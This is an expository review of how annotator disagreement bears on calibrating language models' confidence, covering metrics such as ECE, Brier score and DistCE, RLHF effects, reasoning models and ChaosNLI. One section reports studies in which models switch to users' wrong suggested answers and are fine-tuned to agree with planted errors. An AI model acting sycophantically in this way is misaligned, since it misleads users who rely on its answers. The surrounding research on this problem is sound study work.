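# Using annotator disagreement to get calibrated uncertainty and explanations from language models

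## Annotators, label distributions and calibration

Annotators are people who read texts and label them, for example by marking a comment as toxic, a review as positive, or one sentence as following from another. Developers use the labelled texts to train and test language models. Annotators often give the same text different labels, and for decades researchers treated those differences as noise to remove. A growing number now keep them. If ten out of ten annotators call one comment toxic and six out of ten call another toxic, a model that assigns the same certainty to both fails to reflect how much the annotators agreed.

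### From votes to a label distribution

A labelling project usually starts with researchers writing annotation guidelines, which define each label and explain how to handle awkward cases. These can be a few sentences or a long rulebook. Several annotators then label each item independently. In natural language inference, the annotator reads a premise and a hypothesis and chooses "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes it false, and "neutral" if it does neither. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) introduced MultiNLI, a large collection of such pairs. Workers received instructions and a list of frequently asked questions, and each pair in the checking phase ended up with five labels. The researchers also labelled one percent of those pairs themselves and paid workers a one-dollar bonus for every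 match, which encourages workers to adopt the researchers' reading.

Take a pair that Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, gave to four annotators. According to the premise, low marginal costs mean that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece. The hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as five dollars. Two annotators chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction. Add an imaginary fifth vote for neutral, to keep the arithmetic round, and the count is three, one, one. The majority label is neutral. The label distribution keeps the whole count as shares: neutral 0.6, entailment 0.2, contradiction 0.2. In general, for an item *x* and a label *y*,

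$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\text{number of annotators who chose } y \text{ for } x}{\text{number of annotators who labelled } x}$$

Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025), in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, use two measures to summarize such a distribution as a single number. Dissensus is one minus the largest share. Entropy, the sum of −*p* log *p* over the labels, also depends on how the minority votes are divided. Dissensus is 0.4 for both the three-one-one split and a three-two split, but entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.95 for the first and 0.67 for the second.

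Most datasets keep only the majority label, called the "gold label". *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) reports that in SNLI, MultiNLI's predecessor, annotators were unanimous on 58.3% of the 56,951 pairs with five labels, while no label received three votes on 2.0%. Annotators therefore disagreed on roughly four pairs in ten, and nearly all of that disagreement can't be seen from the gold label alone.

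Five votes are a small sample, though. If 60% of a large population would choose neutral, five people picked at random will cast exactly three neutral votes only about 35% of the time. Much research therefore relies on ChaosNLI, a later collection with 100 labels per item.

### Why annotators disagree

Sometimes the text supports more than one reading. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) gives the example of someone who is asked whether everything is ok and replies "I'm just mad at my agent". A careful annotator could defend labelling that reply as either a yes or a no.

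In other cases, the text is clear and the disagreement comes from differences between annotators. Xu and Jurgens (2026) report in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, that political and racial attitudes correlate with judgments of toxicity, and that community members label gang-related language differently from academic annotators. They also warn against relying too heavily on such links, because demographic traits do not consistently explain how annotators label word similarity, sentiment and natural language inference.

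Annotators can also disagree because the guidelines leave something undefined. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which four annotators rated, from −5 to 5, how far "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" are paraphrases. The ratings were −3, −1, 4 and 5. The annotators probably all understood both questions. A plausible explanation is that they had different ideas of how close two questions must be to count as paraphrases, which instructions could settle.

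Annotators also misread the task, click the wrong button or stop paying attention. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators were inconsistent with themselves around a quarter of the time across four tasks.

Plank coined the term "human label variation" for defensible disagreement between annotators, as opposed to errors. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) point out in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that better training and clearer instructions can reduce errors but cannot remove variation that comes from real ambiguity or subjectivity. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) models the same division statistically, with one component for what each annotator believes the label to be and another for how reliably the annotator expresses that belief.

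Disagreement is informative about a text only if it would recur with a new group of similar annotators. A new group would probably split again over the angry reply to "Everything ok?", whereas a disagreement caused by a misclick provides no information about the text. Disagreement caused by unclear guidelines is harder to classify. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats it as noise because researchers can fix the guidelines, but it is still useful to the person running the project because it shows where the guidelines are unclear.

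Vote counts alone do not separate these causes, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried to do it with explanations. Four annotators labelled 500 inference items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label, 1,933 in all. At least a month later, the same four judged whether each anonymous explanation, including their own, made sense. They accepted 88.57% of their own. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers dropped labels whose explanations their own writers had rejected, and to 0.69 when they kept only those that at least two of the three other annotators accepted. After the annotators' own corrections, items still had an average of 1.5 different labels. Annotators may have withdrawn some labels more because a colleague's argument persuaded them than because they found a mistake, and the items came from a pool already known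 for disagreement, so the exact proportions will not carry over to other data.

In the newspaper pair, the annotator who had chosen entailment rejected the explanation for that label on second reading, and so did everyone else. The annotator who had chosen contradiction also rejected their own explanation, though two colleagues found the reasoning acceptable. Neutral was the only label its own annotators still supported, so the apparent uncertainty in the original count was largely error.

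Annotators also disagree in the preference data used to tune chatbots, where they see two replies to a prompt and pick the better one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual votes behind two public datasets and found that annotators disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In samples of the disputed pairs that they checked by hand, differences in length contributed to 38% of disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and underspecified prompts to about a fifth. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One reply had 356 words and the other 53, and it is hard to call either preference a mistake. Yet reward models, which score replies so that a chatbot can learn to produce high-scoring ones, separated the two replies' scores by about as much on disputed pairs as on agreed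 ones. This held even when Zhang and colleagues trained the models on every vote instead of the majority.

### Calibration and its usual measure

Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its own answer. Calibration is the match between these probabilities and observed frequencies, so a claim about calibration is hard to interpret without knowing which frequencies it refers to. The standard definition uses the frequency of correct answers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct.

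Their main measure, which they took from earlier work, is expected calibration error (ECE). It requires sorting the predictions into *M* bins by confidence and comparing, within each bin, the average confidence with the share of correct answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *B*ₘ is the set of predictions in bin *m*, |*B*ₘ| is the size of that set, *n* is the total number of predictions, acc is accuracy and conf is average confidence. Suppose a model answers ten questions about capital cities, five with confidence 0.9 and five with confidence 0.6.

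| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. The model looks well calibrated on average, with a mean confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.70, because its underconfidence on one half of the questions offsets much of its overconfidence on the other half. Putting all ten predictions into a single bin lowers the ECE to 0.05. Researchers commonly use 10, 15 or 20 bins but have no agreed rule for choosing the number.

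A model can also have a low ECE when its confidence values don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If it assigned 0.7 to each of ten answers and seven were correct, its ECE would be zero, but the values wouldn't show which three were wrong. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, compared several sources of confidence for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, on four classification datasets. The model's written confidence values had an average ECE of 0.235. Random values, which carry no information about correctness, did slightly better, at 0.223.

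A question about a capital has one right answer, but when annotators split three to two on an item, "correct" would have to mean agreeing with the majority. Whether ECE suits such items is disputed. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) observe in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* that researchers interpret the same number in two ways. A 0.6 next to "toxic" may be the probability that the model's answer is right, or the share of people who would call the comment toxic. Checking the first interpretation requires many predictions, while the second applies to each item separately and requires many annotators to check. A common measure for the second is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's distribution and the annotators'. If a model gives three labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and their shares of the votes are 0.6, 0.2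 and 0.2, the distance is half of 0.4, or 0.2.

### Missing knowledge and divided readers

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, while aleatoric uncertainty lies in the thing itself. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may give each answer a probability of one half, as they would for a coin toss. A dictionary would end the uncertainty about the word, but no reference work would help with the coin.

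This difference matters in practice for a model that labels text. The model might give a comment a 50% probability of being toxic because it lacks the meaning of a slang word, in which case a definition would help, or because it represents the comment well, including how evenly readers divide over it. Baan and colleagues conclude that one distribution cannot represent both kinds of uncertainty. They would use it only for variation among people and estimate separately whether the model is likely to be wrong.

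Annotation also shows that the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than textbooks suggest. Uncertainty from the data is supposed to be irreducible, but *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) points out that better guidelines can reduce it if guidelines influence how much people's answers vary. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that some ignorance remains after any amount of data from the same source but can be resolved by a single sample from elsewhere. Something similar seems true of the alien questions. Another hundred ratings under the same instructions would measure the disagreement more precisely without reducing it, whereas adding one sentence on what counts as a paraphrase might remove most of it.

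### Three ways to read a probability from a language model

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and computes a probability for every candidate before it picks one. If the prompt asks for a label, the probability of the token that names "neutral" can serve as the model's confidence in that label. The model already computes this token probability, but Merdjanovska and colleagues note that many commercial services do not return it. It can also be very inaccurate. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told a model how often a biased coin lands heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the odds given in the prompt. The model came much closer when it wrote out a run of 30 flips or stated the odds.

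Repeated sampling means asking the model the same question many times and counting the answers. If the model gives only a label, the counts are mostly a slow way to estimate the label's token probability, provided the sampling settings don't alter that probability. If the model reasons before it answers, the counts also reflect the different lines of reasoning it may take. Each extra answer takes more compute, but a small sample gives only coarse estimates. With four samples, a label's share can only be a multiple of a quarter.

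The remaining option is to ask the model to state a probability. This works with any model, but the answers tend to cluster on a few values. On SST-2, a set of sentences labelled for positive or negative sentiment, Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%. The wording also matters, because "how confident are you in this label?" and "what share of annotators would choose each label?" are different questions. The answer to the second is a stated distribution, which can be compared directly with the annotators' votes.

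Stated confidence performs better in some published comparisons of these methods, while token probability or sampling performs better in others. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) attributes part of this conflict to how researchers set up the comparison, which can change the ranking even when the model's answers stay the same. Researchers also can't simply use a model's uncertainty as a substitute for disagreement among people. Mickus and colleagues studied 29 models and found that signs of difficulty in the models' behaviour were only loosely related to annotator disagreement.

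Annotators, however, worked from guidelines, which a model given only the question lacks. They also left votes and sometimes explanations, and all of this can go into a prompt. Can guidelines and disagreement data in a prompt lead a model to uncertainty that matches people's, and to the reasons people had for it? The reasons need a separate test, because a model could reproduce the votes on the newspaper pair exactly but attribute the split to the readers' politics, when the two annotators who chose neutral had written that the premise gives a minimum price but no maximum.

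## How well models state their confidence when there is one right answer

Researchers first asked language models how likely their own answers were to be right, which is a simpler question than how a group of annotators would divide. The later experiments on disagreement take most of their prompts, sampling methods and error measures from that work, and so have some of the same problems.

### From trained confidence to prompted confidence

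Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to write a confidence next to its answers to arithmetic problems. They first measured how often GPT-3 solved each type of addition and subtraction problem, then used that rate as the target confidence for every answer of that type. This is crude, because an easy problem in a hard category gets a low target. After training on about 10,000 examples, they tested the model on other kinds of arithmetic. One of their measures was the mean squared error, usually called the Brier score:

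$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - z_i)^2$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, *c*ᵢ is the confidence in answer *i*, and *z*ᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25. The Brier score needs no bins, and unlike ECE, it penalizes confidence values that fail to separate right answers from wrong ones.

On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, GPT-3's stated confidence scored 0.220 (lower is better), compared with 0.374 for the token probability of the answer and 0.341 for a constant value. On multiplication and division, stated confidence scored 0.155, about the same as the constant and worse than the token probability's 0.104. GPT-3 had learned something about its own errors, but how much this helped depended on the type of new question. Training may not have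 been necessary, since fifty solved examples in the prompt gave almost the same calibration.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models answer questions and then, in a new prompt, judge each of their own answers "True" or "False". The probability of the token for "True" served as the model's confidence. With no solved examples in the prompt, this probability stayed near 50%. With twenty examples, the largest model (52 billion parameters) was reasonably well calibrated. Including five of the model's own sampled answers in the prompt also helped, at least for short answers.

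They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. For each question they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times marked "I know" and 10 times marked "I don't know", so the model learned a proportion from many yes-or-no labels. A three-one-one vote among annotators can be represented in training data in the same way. The predictions transferred only partly to new tasks. After training on trivia alone, the largest model's AUROC was 0.864 on trivia but 0.606 on a story-completion test. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, and guessing gives 0.5.

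Most of this work used base models, which only learn to predict text. The chatbots that people actually use go through further tuning, and their providers often withhold token probabilities. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, therefore compared the confidence that five tuned chatbots stated with the share of ten sampled answers that agreed, which stood in for the token probability. Strictly speaking, their well-known result is about stated confidence against repeated sampling. These are the ECE values for GPT-4:

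| Question set | Ten sampled answers | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ (school science) | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

Stated confidence did better than sampling on all three sets. Asking for four candidate answers, each with a probability, helped a great deal on the two sets with the largest errors. But on SciQ, Claude 1's stated confidence in a single guess had a higher ECE than sampling (0.265 against 0.216).

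Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, reported less encouraging results. Across five models and eight question sets, most stated confidence values lay between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five. Average ECE fell from 0.520 for GPT-3 to 0.180 for GPT-4, but even GPT-4's AUROC was only 0.627. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 answered 93.6% correctly and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was low, at 0.064, but its stated confidence could not be used to identify the wrong answers.

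Sampling worked better in their tests. Replacing GPT-3.5's single stated confidence with the agreement among five reasoned answers raised average AUROC from 0.564 to 0.730, and AUROC on GSM8K from 0.548 to 0.927. In the experiments by Tian and colleagues, sampling mostly did worse than stated confidence. The choice of questions probably explains much of the conflict. A model that works through a calculation can go wrong in a different place each time, so its wrong answers vary, but a common misconception may produce the same wrong answer in all ten samples.

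### How tuning distorts token probabilities

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a chatbot learns to produce replies that a reward model scores highly, while a penalty discourages it from drifting too far from the model it started as. Nothing in this objective rewards a probability for matching a frequency. If the reward model fits people's choices exactly, the best policy for two possible replies, A and B, satisfies

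$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the starting model, π the tuned one, *q* the share of people who prefer A, and β the weight of the penalty. Suppose the starting model produces A and B equally often, 60% of people prefer A, and β is 0.1. The ratio is then 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, so the tuned model produces A about 98% of the time. A 60–40 division of opinion has all but vanished. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that RLHF over-represents the majority preference in this way, and concludes that tuned models should show high confidence in almost everything they generate, whether or not it is accurate.

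*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the same distortion appears on multiple-choice questions, across different models and preference-tuning methods. The earlier argument doesn't guarantee this, because it covers only preferences between replies at the end point of ideal training.

Temperature scaling can easily undo some of the damage that RLHF does to calibration. It raises every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one. With *T* = 2.5 and two options, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.86, and 0.90 becomes 0.71. Kadavath and colleagues tested RLHF models that looked badly calibrated and found that this setting largely fixed their calibration on three different tests. This suggests that tuning had mainly made the probabilities too extreme, rather than changed their order. Kadavath and colleagues caution that heavier training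 could harm calibration in ways that no temperature would fix.

Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check has a different flaw. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, guessing costs nothing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that such training worsens calibration, and proposes subtracting the squared error of the stated confidence from the reward:

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

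Under a squared-error penalty, a wrong answer stated with 0.9 confidence scores −0.81, while one stated with 0.2 confidence scores −0.04. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *c*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*², which is smallest when the model states the true probability (*c* = *p*).

The reward can only act on confidence values that the model produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three small open models stated confidence below 0.5 in under 5% of responses before this kind of training, so there were few low values to reward. When they trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with the reward above, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but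 its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. To address this, they added supervised training before reinforcement learning, using examples spread evenly over the range of confidence values. This improved both calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

### Reasoning models and overconfidence today

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, often trying alternatives or revising earlier steps. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six open reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts built on the same base models. Across six question sets, the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. (The two main results tables give identical figures for QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, so one set may be a copying error.) Greater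 accuracy does not explain the whole gain. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen2.5-Instruct had similar accuracy (72.7% and 71.8%), but their expected calibration errors were 0.042 and 0.129.

To find the cause, Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning and had the model answer again from the edited text. Removing the passages about its own confidence raised the ECE on TriviaQA only from 0.042 to 0.063. Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" raised it to 0.109. Removing the alternatives and reversals, so that the reasoning led directly to the final answer, raised it to 0.161, about as bad as with no reasoning. Considering rival answers seems to matter more than reflecting on confidence, which would also explain why asking for four guesses helped GPT-4. Non-reasoning models also improved when the prompt contained three examples of this style of reasoning.

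Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found a similar advantage in a preregistered study of 11 models. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The most informative of the six tests, LifeEval, gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers compared these probabilities with ones from US life tables. For the one-year margin, the average stated probability was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For the twenty-year margin, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The models' confidence rose as the margin widened, but not by enough. The correlation between stated and true probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. The second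 group included some much smaller and older models, so the difference can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

More reasoning does not always improve calibration. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four reasoning models from around the start of 2025. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers, and became more overconfident when made to reason more. Asking a model to look for flaws in its own reasoning improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This doesn't contradict Yoon and colleagues, who compared reasoning with no reasoning and also found no dependable gain from forcing a model to reason for longer.

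More recent models differ widely in how well they state their confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished four-option questions to 15 commercial models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for picking at random and always stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models in the test, was the worst at 0.367. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort, so extra reasoning helped it only up to the standard setting.

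Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question in ConfidenceBench. But these types ranged from calculations to the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, and a model can get much of a good score just by recognizing the type of question. A good score is harder to get on annotated datasets, because all the items belong to one task and clear cases can differ only subtly from doubtful ones.

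Some later models are also overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026), an audit of question answering, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the audit's clean condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

Models' stated confidence may be poorly calibrated partly because of how they turn internal information into words. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activations contain a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is correct, but that the stated confidence follows a nearly unrelated direction. Reading the correctness signal and adjusting the output to match it improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. This method requires access to the model's internals, so someone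 who can only write prompts can't use it.

### When the prompt suggests an answer

Merely mentioning an answer in a prompt can change a model's confidence in that answer. The disagreement experiments have to account for this, because a prompt that includes the annotators' votes, or one annotator's reason for a label, also suggests an answer to the model.

In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) describe a model with no information about a person called Kang Ji-hwan. It might assign 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate prompt, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. To test for this, they had Qwen3-8B separately judge up to ten rival answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. The probabilities often added up to more than 1, and the totals tended to be higher for questions the model had answered wrongly.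 This fits their hypothesis that a suggestion influences the model more when it has less information. A general leaning towards "yes" could also push the totals above 1, but it would not so easily explain why they were higher for the questions answered wrongly.

Their correction divides the model's confidence in an answer by its total confidence in that answer and all its rivals, so each birth year in the example gets 0.6 / 1.2, or 50%. They then average the result with the fraction of repeated samples that gave that answer. This combination was better calibrated with ten calls to the model than repeated sampling was with a hundred.

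Suggestions can also change the answer itself. In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) had a simulated user propose an answer before the model gave its own. One task was to forecast how a conversation would end, such as whether a negotiation would lead to a deal. When every suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell by 45 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 21 for the much larger Qwen2 72B. When every suggestion was right, accuracy rose by 31 and 18 points, respectively.

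The confidence estimates in that task became more accurate when users made suggestions, even when all the suggestions were wrong. But Sicilia and colleagues had first fitted a correction that converted the models' stated confidence into a probability of being right, and they refitted it for each mix of right and wrong suggestions. If nearly all the suggestions are wrong and the model tends to follow them, a correction that lowers every estimate will do well. The result is therefore little evidence that the uncorrected number a user would see is accurate.

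Training a model to agree with suggestions seems to harm its calibration only slightly. Despite its title, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a small difference between a model rewarded for agreeing with planted wrong answers and a comparison model. The largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin was 0.223 for the rewarded model and 0.213 for the comparison model.

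All of these experiments suggest a particular answer to the model, whereas a prompt about disagreement tells it that annotators were divided. A model told that annotators disagreed about a comment may lower its confidence because the information helps it recognize a real ambiguity, or it may do so for any comment accompanied by such a sentence. Adding the same sentence to comments on which annotators agreed would help distinguish between these explanations.

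### Why a good score here may not carry over

Almost all of this work scores confidence against an answer key or a recorded outcome. Xiong and colleagues restrict their tests to questions with a unique answer, and Mei and colleagues assume a fixed truth for every question. LifeEval comes closest to the problem of disagreement because it scores confidence against a proportion. But that proportion comes from a public table that may well have been in the models' training data, and no such table shows how readers will divide over a new comment.

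A model can therefore be well calibrated about its own answers and still forecast people's votes badly, and later experiments found that reasoning models are weak at such forecasts. The two goals can conflict. Suppose annotators split six to four on every item and a model always names the majority label. If the answer key uses majority labels, the model is right every time and should state a confidence of 1, but a confidence of 0.6 would describe the annotators.

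## What confidence should match when people disagree

When annotators split six to four on every item and a model always picks the majority label, it could defensibly report a confidence of 1, the rate at which it matches the majority, or 0.6, the share of annotators who agree with it. Researchers have debated this choice mainly using one dataset, ChaosNLI, which has enough votes per item to measure the split.

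### A hundred votes on each item

The task is natural language inference, which means labeling a premise and hypothesis as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Many of the pairs come from SNLI. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) describes how each SNLI worker read an image caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Each SNLI pair therefore had an intended label from the start, but later readers still disagreed about many of these pairs.

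In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new votes for each of 1,514 SNLI pairs and 1,599 MultiNLI pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. They checked the quality of workers on other pairs that more than 95% of people label the same way, because disagreement on the main pairs was what they wanted to measure. Workers had to get five easy pairs right before they could start, and 39.9% failed. After a short training phase, about one pair in ten was a hidden test, and anyone whose accuracy on these fell below 75% had to stop.

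| Premise | Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone glides at sunrise with a huge parachute | The person is falling to safety | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A woman on a bench wears headphones | She is listening to music | 7 | 93 | 0 |
| An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom | The woman is sewing | 35 | 31 | 34 |

Three of the five original annotators had chosen entailment for the woman with headphones, so SNLI's gold label was entailment, which only seven people in a hundred support. The majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. These rates are high because Nie and colleagues picked pairs with narrow majorities. The changed labels make up 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of the full MultiNLI development set.

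The disagreement also recurred with new people. For 200 pairs from each source, Nie and colleagues collected another 100 votes per pair from a second group. They compared distributions with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1. The two groups were 0.06 apart on the SNLI pairs and 0.07 on the MultiNLI pairs. The best of nine language models was 0.22 and 0.31 away from the human votes, and on the MultiNLI pairs, assigning one third to each label came closer than any of the models. This is unsurprising because the models weren't trained to predict votes, but it shows that predicting the majority label well is not enough to match the vote distribution.

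Even 100 votes don't show how sure each annotator was. The instructions told workers to choose the best category even when they felt uncertain, so the even split over the parachute could come from two equal groups who were sure of their choices or from a hundred people who were each close to indifferent. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), which is about preferences between two replies, defines its target as annotators' average probability of preferring a given reply, which is one half in both cases.

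### An exact forecast with a poor score

Suppose annotators split 70/30 on each of ten items, and two predictors both predict the majority label every time. One assigns it a confidence of 0.7 and the other a confidence of 1.0.

| | States 0.7 | States 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that match the majority label | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| ECE against the majority label | 0.3 | 0 |
| Total variation distance from the votes | 0 | 0.3 |

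The first predictor has the worse ECE even though it matches the split among annotators exactly, while the second has a perfect ECE even though its confidence doesn't reflect that three people in ten would disagree.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that any sensible calibration measure should give a perfect score to a classifier that outputs the true distribution of human judgments for each item. They apply expected calibration error (ECE) to an oracle that reports the observed vote shares. The oracle's top label is always the majority label, so its accuracy is 1 in every bin, but its confidence is below 1 wherever anyone dissented. Its ECE is therefore 1 minus its average confidence, however the bins are chosen. On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, the oracle's ECE is 0.25 rather than 0, because the majority label gets about 75% of the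 votes on average.

For comparison, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a text model from 2019, on SNLI. Its ECE was 0.14, so by this measure it is better calibrated than the human votes, even though it often misjudges how those votes split.

They propose three replacements, each of which compares the model's distribution *f*(*x*) with the vote shares *π*(*x*) on single items. The human entropy calibration error (EntCE) is the difference in entropy:

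$$\text{EntCE}(x) = H(f(x)) - H(\pi(x))$$

A negative EntCE means that the model is more decided than the annotators. EntCE doesn't depend on which labels get the probability, so it is zero if the model gives entailment 0.7 and neutral 0.3 but the votes are the other way round. The human ranking calibration score (RankCS) is the share of items on which the model ranks all the labels in the same order as the annotators. It would reflect that mistake, but it doesn't measure the size of the probabilities. The human distribution calibration error (DistCE) is the total variation distance between *f*(*x*) and *π*(*x*), which is 0.4 in the swapped example. It is the strictest of the three.

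Baan and colleagues also applied temperature scaling to RoBERTa, since earlier work had recommended it as a way to capture disagreement.

| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, scaled | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority label | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE against the majority label | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| RankCS (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Average size of EntCE | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
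| Average DistCE | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

Temperature scaling removed most of the ECE but brought the model's probabilities only a little closer to the annotators' votes. It cannot change the order of the labels, so accuracy and RankCS stayed the same. The average EntCE went from −0.26 to +0.12, so the scaled model was less certain than the annotators, on average. Scaling left fewer items with very large errors, but also fewer that the model got almost exactly right. Baan and colleagues chose their temperature of 2.0 on the test items, so 0.03 is about the best ECE the method could reach. Someone who tuned the temperature on separate data would probably do a little worse.

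To see what good DistCE values look like, they built two artificial classifiers, each of which used the label shares in a sample of 20 of the 100 human votes as its prediction. The two classifiers' errors were distributed almost identically, with a total variation distance of 0.022. The distance between the first classifier's error distribution and RoBERTa's was 0.500, and for scaled RoBERTa it was 0.454. The comparison somewhat favours the artificial classifiers, because their 20 votes were also among the 100 used for scoring, but this overlap can't explain such a large gap.

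The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between real models. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, fine-tuned the text model DeBERTa on ChaosNLI twice, once with majority labels and once with all the votes. The majority-label version did better on ECE against the majority label (0.036 against 0.098), but the entropy of its predictions correlated less with the entropy of the votes (0.487 against 0.643). A developer who chose by ECE would have kept the version that was worse at identifying which items divide people, with no gain in accuracy (0.769 against 0.778).

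### Why majority labels give the wrong temperature

In practice, developers choose the temperature *T* with a set of labelled items that the model has not trained on. They pick the value that minimizes

$$L(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_T(y_i \mid x_i)$$

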